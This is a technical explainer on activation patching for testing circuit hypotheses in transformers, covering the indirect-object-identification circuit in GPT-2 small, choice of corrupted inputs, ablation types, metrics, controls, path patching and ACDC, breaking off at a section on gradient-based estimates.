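# Testing circuit hypotheses with activation patching, and how intervention effects vary across layers

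## What a circuit hypothesis claims and what a patch tests

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the value of one part with the value it had on another input, and measures how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, use the method mostly to test circuit hypotheses. A circuit hypothesis is a proposal that a small set of parts, connected in a stated way, produces some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

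### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in small models is a list of several hundred numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

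Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position, which means it copies more of that position's value (the information available to copy). The MLP is a small feedforward network that works on each position separately.

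Neither heads nor MLPs overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and point out that it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. If h(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

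where a(l) is the summed output of that layer's attention heads and m(l) is the output of its MLP.

A transformer is easy to write as a graph because the stream is a sum. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers number both from 0, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Its input at any position is (up to a rescaling step) a sum of 118 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 108 earlier heads and the outputs of 9 earlier MLPs. Each term is a route by which one component's output reaches another. The model's computational graph has a node for every component and an edge for every such route. The graph is dense because every component has an edge to every component in every later layer. Most of those edges may not matter for a particular behaviour, and the graph alone does not show which ones do.

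### What the proposer of a circuit is committed to

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Proposing a circuit means making claims about which components matter, what each one does, and how they connect. A researcher may pick the right heads but misdescribe what they do, or describe them correctly but be wrong about which head feeds which, so one experiment rarely settles a circuit hypothesis. Patching a single component most directly tests whether that component matters. Learning what it does requires choosing the inputs more carefully.

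Calling a circuit "responsible for" a behaviour is somewhat imprecise. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges could carry out the same computation. It is therefore safer to speak of "a circuit" for a behaviour than "the circuit".

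### The three runs

The basic procedure takes three runs of the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, they feed in the prompt and store the internal vectors at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
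3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run, noise included, but at one layer and one position they put back the stored clean vector. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried enough information to bring the answer back in that setting. Meng and colleagues call the drop in probability from the clean run to the corrupted run the total effect, and the recovery from restoring one vector that vector's indirect effect. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. The model has one such vector for each token at each of its 48 layers, and restoring only the one at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop.

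This direction, clean into corrupted, is denoising; the reverse, noising, puts a corrupted value into a clean run to see what breaks.

### Why a patch is better evidence than a probe

A common alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal values. If the probe succeeds, those values contain the information, but later parts of the network may not use it.

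*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between what a circuit hypothesis claims and what one patch tests, using a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the hypothesis is that one location in the network holds x + y, and that the network adds z afterwards. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the value at that location with the value from a run on (4, 5, 6) must change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Fully establishing the hypothesis would require the output to match the prediction for every such pair of inputs, and also for patches to the location that is supposed to hold z.

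They also build a network for which the proposal is false. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and its output depends only on the second. A probe recovers x + y perfectly from the first unit, so the probe succeeds on both networks. Only patching distinguishes them. In this network, patching the first unit leaves the output at 6 because that unit's output weight is zero.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point to another advantage, which is that researchers can run the same input through a network twice and change one internal value between the runs. The change in output is the effect of that replacement on that input. In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so researchers have to compare groups and hope that the groups are alike. It is still uncertain how far a result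 from one input carries over to others. And if a component's replacement value is the same as its original value, the swap changes nothing, however much the model depends on that component.

### Where the method came from

Several groups arrived at the same operation between 2020 and 2022, which is why it has so many names. Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set chosen neurons to the values they have under "man", and measured how much of the shift in probabilities this reproduced. Geiger and colleagues used the swap to test whether a network implements a given algorithm, and called it an interchange intervention. Geiger had introduced that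 technique with other co-authors in 2020, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later built a general theory around it. Meng and colleagues named their noise-and-restore version causal tracing and used it to look for where a model recalls facts. Wang and colleagues then used patching to identify a circuit of 26 heads for a natural-language task, and added a variant, path patching, that targets the connections between components. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) treats the three older names as synonyms for activation patching.

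### The running example: indirect-object identification

Wang and colleagues chose the task of indirect-object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

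IOI remains a standard test case. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses it on LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the published circuit as a set of test heads whose roles earlier work had already established.

One can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this procedure. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, which is John in the example.

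| Class | Heads | Active at → attends to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Copies information about "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | Marks the name as a repeat and records where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | Produces the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
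| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" → second "John" | Turns the name-mover heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" → "Mary" | Copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" → names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" → mostly names | Moves names when the regular name-mover heads are out of action |

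How the heads connect matters as much as which heads are on the list. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads write a signal about the position of the first "John" into the residual stream. The S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the final position, where it enters the queries of the name-mover heads. Those heads then attend to "Mary" more than to "John", and they copy what they attend to. It is less clear why the model has heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

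The proposal covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place throughout, and when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer's, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The MLPs therefore contribute something that the circuit does not explain, and "26 heads perform the task" means that 26 heads perform it with all the MLPs still running.

### Predictions that a patch could refute

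One patch takes the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from a run on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and inserts them into the run on the original prompt. If these heads determine which name the name-mover heads avoid, the answer should flip to "John", even though the correct answer to the original prompt is still "Mary". If they do some unrelated job, the logit difference should stay near its baseline of 3.55 in this experiment. Wang and colleagues found that it fell to −3.16, almost an exact reversal.

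They also separated two things that the heads might transmit, the identity of the repeated name and its position. To invert the position alone, they took the heads' outputs from sentences that swap the two names in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went to the store") and keep John as the giver. The logit difference fell to −0.99. Inverting the identity alone left it at 1.77. Across all six combinations that they tried, the logit difference was close to

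2.31 × P + 0.99 × T,

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and T is 1 for the original name, −1 for the inverted one and 0 for an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the baseline. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity, which is more than one would have guessed from the three-step procedure.

The duplicate-token and induction heads allow a stricter test, because the hypothesis predicts both a large drop and almost none, depending on the patch. If these heads supply the position signal, patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal should cause about as large a drop as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in their outputs from sentences with other names in the same places should cause almost no drop. The first drop was at least 88% of the S-inhibition drop, and the second was less than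 8%. The second result is useful because the drop should have been large if these heads passed along the name itself.

A third prediction failed. If the three name-mover heads alone write the answer, removing them should ruin performance. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages from sentences about unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They therefore added the backup name-mover heads to the circuit.

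He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, have since tested the same model by replacing the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from a donor sentence that had a different repeated name. They counted a success whenever the model then ranked the donor's answer first. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had three heads, and no single head or pair among the model's 144 was enough. This count is not directly comparable to the 26 heads of the published circuit, because the three heads only had to carry the donor's answer while the rest of the model kept running, whereas the 26 had to perform the task with all the other heads knocked out.

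The same experiment shows that such a result may not hold in other models. He and colleagues repeated it on five models that have GPT-2 small's architecture and differ from one another only in their random training seed. Two heads sufficed in each of the five, although all six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the task. A circuit hypothesis is a claim about one trained network, and similar accuracy in another model with the same architecture is poor evidence that it uses the same circuit.

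## Choosing the inputs, the replacement value and the measure

Before patching, a researcher has to choose which two inputs to compare, which direction to patch in, what to replace the original value with, and how to score the output.

### The pair of inputs

A patch copies a vector from one position in one run to the same position in another, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. If the tokenizer split one of the names into two tokens, every later position would shift by one and vectors would be copied to the wrong words. The simplest remedy is to use only names that are single tokens. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses names that are single tokens in every model it tests.

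The two prompts should differ as little as possible. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation identifies those that process the language, even though the model may recall the fact in the same way. Swapping a value that is the same in both runs has no effect, so a researcher can study one part of a computation without understanding the rest. For the same reason, a null result may only show that the prompts did not differ in what the component responds to.

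Five corrupted versions of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" illustrate the choice. Heimersheim and Nanda list most of them.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | The correct answer and its position |
| John, Mary … Mary | The correct answer, but not its position |
| John, Mary … John | The position of the answer, but not the answer |
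| Mary, John … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | Every name, and whether any occurs twice |

These choices can change which heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared them systematically for the first time. They patched the clean output of one GPT-2 small head at a time into the corrupted run and averaged the effects over 500 IOI prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean over heads. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they detected seven heads using the logit difference: one induction head (5.5), three S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6, 8.10), one name-mover head (9.9) and both negative name-mover heads. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones,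 still using the logit difference, they detected only all three name-mover heads and both negative name-mover heads.

This difference makes sense because the first experiment's corrupted prompt still contains both names, and only the signal about which one repeats has changed. In the other experiment, "Mary" is gone, so restoring an S-inhibition head can only redirect attention among wrong names, whereas restoring a name-mover head brings "Mary" back directly. Together, the two experiments identified nine of the 26 heads.

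Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the input when exploring, because these show what each component tracks. For confirming a finished hypothesis, they recommend wide changes, because these vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For example, if a name is replaced with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is not quite the same as producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore fixes the counterfactual input for each prompt.

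### Why Gaussian noise fell out of favour

Corrupting the input with Gaussian noise, as Meng and colleagues did, is convenient because it doesn't require a second prompt. But the noise produces embeddings unlike any the model received in training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing fact.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token swaps on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts of equal length with different answers. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the findings of Meng and colleagues. With swaps, the peak was barely visible. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, however, swaps gave the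 sharper peak, by up to a factor of four.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism itself comes from IOI. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. Under noise, head 0.10 also appeared harmful on two of their three measures, although Wang and colleagues had found that this duplicate-token head helps. Zhang and Nanda offer this as tentative evidence, and it fits a simple explanation, which is that head 0.10 is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly.

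Another drawback of noise is that someone has to choose how much to add. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still complete the prompt correctly with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. In 2024 they wrote that researchers seldom used the method any more. It remains an option when no comparable token of the same length exists.

Restoring several layers together can also produce a higher peak effect than summing their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared these sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peaks of the sums. They advise patching single layers first and attributing any window's effect to the window as a whole.

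### Noising and denoising

Noising (patching a corrupted value into the clean run) and denoising (patching a clean value into the corrupted run) are not symmetric. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a circuit in which components A and B affect the output only through a third component, C.

Let each component be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Suppose first that C = A AND B, so C is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and then that C = A OR B, so C is 1 if at least one input is 1.

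| | Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) | A noised (A = 0, B = 1) | A denoised (A = 1, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, noising A changes the output from 1 to 0, which shows that A matters. Denoising A leaves the output at 0 because B is still corrupted, so A looks irrelevant. In the OR circuit, noising A leaves the output at 1 because B is still clean, while denoising A changes it from 0 to 1, so only denoising shows that A matters. The same holds for B by symmetry, and either noising or denoising C shows that C matters. Noising A and denoising B put this circuit into the same state, so the two experiments differ only in the baseline used for comparison.

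Real transformers contain both AND and OR structures. A head that needs the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and a pair of heads that can substitute for each other behaves like an OR gate. Such substitution is one reason removing the three name-mover heads reduced GPT-2 small's performance so little.

Noising is only loosely a test of which components are necessary, and denoising is even more loosely a test of which are sufficient, though both are often described this way. In the OR circuit, noising A or B alone leaves the output intact, so neither appears necessary, yet noising both destroys it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up example to show the problem with "sufficient". Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer then combines the two words and raises the logit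 for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but the neuron's clean value already depends on the head and both embeddings, since the model computed it in a run where all of these were clean. Denoising thus identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which the needed information passes, and reveals little about what lies upstream. In this example, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings.

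Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this asymmetry to classify the edges of a circuit. They added a third gate, ADDER, where C = A + B. Its clean output is 2, its corrupted output is 0, and patching either input gives 1, so noising and denoising each detect both inputs. In GPT-2 small, they extracted one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They labelled edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, though this follows almost directly from how they labelled the edges. On IOI, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different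 roles, and the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups.

The labels depend on the two circuits having about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND. Other kinds of gate may exist, and comparing two lists of edges cannot identify them.

The choice between noising and denoising matters more for some input pairs than for others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two methods estimate different quantities. The difference is an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. They then ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each method. For IOI with the names swapped, the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With unrelated names it was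 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. They describe noising as the current default, but with unrelated names it seems worth the extra compute to run both.

### What to put in place of the original value

Noising with a value from another prompt is a form of ablation, usually called resample ablation. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts, so the three methods remove different things.

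Suppose a head's output along some direction is 10 on the clean prompt, 8 on average, and 7 on the donor prompt. Zero ablation removes all 10, including the roughly 8 that the head writes on almost any prompt and that later layers may treat as a constant. Mean ablation removes only the 2 that distinguish this prompt from the average. Resample ablation changes the output by 3, replacing the clean prompt's information with the donor's. The patched head then supports "John" if the donor is the prompt with the names swapped, and neither of the original names if the donor has unrelated names.

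Zero ablation is therefore the bluntest of the three. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tested zero and mean ablation while cutting models down to the parts that a task needs, and found that more components had to be kept for good performance with zero ablation. The likely reason is that zeroing even an irrelevant head can disrupt later heads that matter. Zero ablation is still useful when no second prompt is available. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score responses, usually to train another model), offers it for that case, with a warning about the unnatural activations it causes. The library's default is noising, with a preferred response as the clean input and a rejected one as the corrupted input.

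Mean ablation has a subtler fault because, as Makou and colleagues note, an average need not resemble any of the values that went into it. If a component's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre, a value the component never produces. The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with unrelated names, which averages out only the names and keeps whatever the sentences have in common.

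Resample ablation avoids this because it uses a replacement value that the component really takes on some input. Mueller and colleagues, who built their benchmark on it, say several groups prefer it for this reason. However, somebody has to construct suitable donor prompts. A real value for one component can also clash with the rest of the run, so resampling can still produce an unnatural internal state.

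*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that hurts performance least, found by gradient descent. A constant carries no information about the input, and no other constant would do less damage, so the remaining loss is a fairer measure of how much the component's information contributes to performance. Under zero or mean ablation, part of the loss may come from a poorly chosen constant. The choice of ablation also affects the scores of whole circuits, sometimes severely.

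### Measuring the change

The logit difference is the usual measure. It doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally, which makes it suitable for studying how the model chooses between two names. The logits are also nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed vector to the stream adds roughly a fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of what the other components have done.

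To compare prompts, researchers usually normalise. For denoising, the score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 0.6 in the patched run. The score is (0.6 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 0.6, so the patch recovered 60% of the difference. For noising, the score measures the loss from the clean run instead, so a patch that lowered the clean run's logit difference to 0.6 would score (3.0 − 0.6) / 6.0 = 0.4. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A negative score in a denoising experiment means the restored component pushed the model further from the right answer.

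The score can mislead when the corrupted prompt swaps the names. If a patch damages the model so that it no longer prefers either name, the logit difference is 0 and the score is (0 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 0.5. A patch can therefore score 0.5 by removing the preference for the wrong name without restoring the preference for the right one, so a score of 0.6 is less impressive than it looks. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. The problem is smaller with unrelated names, because the corrupted run should have little preference between "Mary" and "John" to begin with.

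A measure can also mislead when it divides by a small number. On arithmetic in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried an earlier measure that divides the gain in the correct answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run, which is usually tiny after a token swap. The measure produced an extremely sharp peak, mainly because of the small denominator.

Probability is more intuitive than logit difference, but it is not linear in the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure can therefore change where a computation appears to happen. In the factual-recall experiment with swaps, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle subject tokens. The ratio was 4.33 for probability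 but only 1.22 for logit difference.

Probability also cannot go below zero, which can hide components that lower the probability of the correct answer. GPT-2 small gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03 after the second "John" was changed to "Mary", so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The mean effect over heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was two standard deviations below the mean, or 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all the remaining probability to be detected. Negative name-mover head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, and Zhang and Nanda missed it with probability but found it with the logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability before patching was 0.0005, and they detected neither of the two negative heads with probability.

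This blind spot mainly affects denoising. In a noising experiment, disabling a harmful head raises the probability of the right answer, and the clean average of 0.48 leaves plenty of room for that increase.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) log [P_clean(t) / P(t)],

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary and P is the distribution in the run under test. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it rises whether the answer becomes less likely or more likely than in the clean run. A circuit that leaves out the harmful heads cannot earn a perfect score for outperforming the model. On the other hand, the measure picks up changes that have nothing to do with the task. It was also not the most sensitive measure in every case: when Zhang and Nanda changed only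 the names in the opening clause, the logit difference revealed both negative heads and the KL divergence revealed neither.

Accuracy and rank are poor measures for exploration. If many components each contribute a little, the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold appears to account for the whole effect. Accuracy and rank are more useful for a final check of whether the model still gets the answer right. Once the model has run, calculating several measures takes almost no extra compute, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating them all. They trust the logit difference most where the results disagree.

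Later work has kept much of what Zhang and Nanda recommended. Mueller and colleagues adopted the logit difference because of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, but added that no measure is perfect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, kept the fixed counterfactual inputs. However, noising experiments, which put corrupted values into clean runs, are now more common. Zhang and Nanda only put clean values into corrupted runs, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and left noising to future work, so their numbers do not necessarily apply to it.

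### Controls

Overwriting a dozen heads may change a model's answers regardless of what those heads do, so a good experiment includes patches that should fail if the hypothesis is right. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) includes such patches. In each prompt, three-word patterns built from arbitrary words all follow the same rule, either ABA (the third word repeats the first) or ABB (the third word repeats the second), and the model has to complete a new pattern. Earlier work had identified heads for three stages: turning words into abstract variables, continuing the pattern over those variables, and retrieving the actual word.

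Gemma 2-2B completed ABA patterns correctly about 17% of the time with one example in the prompt and 99% of the time with ten. Wessel patched the outputs of the circuit's heads from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts. One control patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. Another patched the second-stage heads with values from a shuffled-token donor, a prompt with the same rule but entirely different words.

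| Accuracy on ABA with one example (%) | No patch | Random heads | Second stage, matched donor | Second stage, shuffled donor | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 9.0 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 30.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 95.5 |

Patching random heads lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in Gemma and raised it by 7 in Llama, so a fair test compares a circuit patch with both the random patch and the unpatched model. In Llama, patching all three stages raised accuracy 35 points above the unpatched model but only 28 above the random patch. Random heads are still a fairly weak control, because Wessel drew them from heads that had already shown no significant effect.

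The shuffled donor instead tests whether the heads carry particular words or only the rule. Wessel states that a matched donor must beat both controls before one can credit the circuit, but in Llama the second-stage heads did exactly as well with the shuffled donor. This suggests that these heads carry the rule and not the particular words, as the hypothesis claims, so the tie does not count against the circuit. In Gemma and Qwen, the shuffled donor recovered only part of the gain, so their heads probably also carry something about the words.

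A third control tests whether the size of the intervention alone explains its effect. Wessel added a single vector, built from the average outputs of 29 heads, to Gemma's residual stream on prompts with no examples, and accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%. A random vector of the same length gave 0%, so the gain depended on the vector's direction.

Finally, testing every head requires a threshold that accounts for the number of tests. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads followed a normal distribution, six or seven would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean by chance. Wessel used a permutation test instead. In each of 5,000 rounds, the test randomly flips the sign of each prompt pair's scores, recomputes the average for every head, and records the largest. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of those maxima, which keeps the chance of any false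 detection across all heads at about 5%.

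## Testing the connections between components

When a researcher corrupts the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 in GPT-2 small and the logit difference falls, the result shows that the head matters but not which later components carry its effect. The head writes to the residual stream, which every later component reads. It has 113 direct connections in total, to four MLPs, the final logits, and the query, key and value inputs of 36 later heads. The circuit hypothesis is mainly about three of these connections, which go to the query inputs of the three name-mover heads. Patching the whole head changes all 113 inputs at once.

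Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate the problem with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)).

The input reaches the output by four routes: directly, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, and through f₀ and then f₁. Suppose that f₁ ignores whatever f₀ has written. Both layers still matter, so a list of important layers cannot express this hypothesis, and corrupting f₀ disturbs two routes together. The solution is to give each route its own copy of the input:

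output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃)).

If the hypothesis is right, corrupting x₃ alone leaves the output unchanged.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a route in a transformer. The following steps apply it to the connection from head 8.6 to the query of name-mover head 9.9, using a donor prompt with three unrelated names.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the donor prompt, and store every head's output from both runs.
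2. Start a third run on the original prompt, and replace the output of the sender, head 8.6, with its value from the donor run.
3. In this third run, hold every other head at its stored output from the original prompt. The change can then reach head 9.9 only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
4. Record the query that head 9.9 would now compute at the final token, and discard the rest of the run.
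5. Run the model on the original prompt a fourth time, with head 8.6 back to normal, and insert the recorded query into head 9.9. Let everything later recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. They first identified the name-mover heads by using the final logits as the receiver. They then used the same procedure to patch the queries of all three name-mover heads together, trying each head as the sender and averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only the four S-inhibition heads caused a significant drop. Patching all four at once made the name-mover heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

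Testing a head's effects through the queries, keys and values of later heads separately can reveal differences that patching the whole head would combine into one net effect. For example, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the values of the S-inhibition heads but hurt it through the keys of the same heads.

Because the MLPs recompute in step 3, the measured effect of 8.6 on 9.9 includes any effect that passes through the layer 8 MLP. A stricter test would hold that MLP's output fixed too. The procedure also measures the connection only when all the other routes carry their original values, and the connection might matter more or less if those routes were corrupted.

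Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of routes and used it to test the standard account of induction heads. When "Nathan" has appeared earlier in a text and the model reads "N" again, it predicts "athan". On the standard account, a previous-token head marks "athan" as the token that followed "N", and an induction head finds that mark through its keys and copies "athan". The induction head's queries and values need only the tokens themselves. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the researchers corrupted every route into the two induction heads except the ones in this account. On their scale, 100% means the corruption did not change the loss on any token, and 0% means it changed the loss as much as corrupting every route through the two heads.

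The original account scored 28.2%. It included the right induction heads but omitted many of the connections they depend on. In particular, several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and pass that token on, so the induction heads receive it by more than one route. Allowing such routes, along with a small change to the keys, raised the score to 48.6%.

### Pruning edge by edge

Path patching works well when a researcher already suspects a connection, but testing every connection requires far more computation. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Of these edges, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. Testing each edge on 200 pairs of prompts, with one forward pass per pair, would take about 6.5 million passes for one task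 in a very small model.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the full graph and visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's value with the corrupted one, and measures the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

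"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC on the Greater-Than task, where the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. It was less reliable on two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms. There it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

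The order of the tests can also matter, because each test runs with all previously rejected edges corrupted. In the OR circuit, where A or B alone can keep C active, the algorithm discards the edge it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results.

ACDC tests each edge at most once, but GPT-2 small still requires tens of thousands of passes over the dataset. Larger models require far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, not counting edges.

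### Estimating effects from gradients

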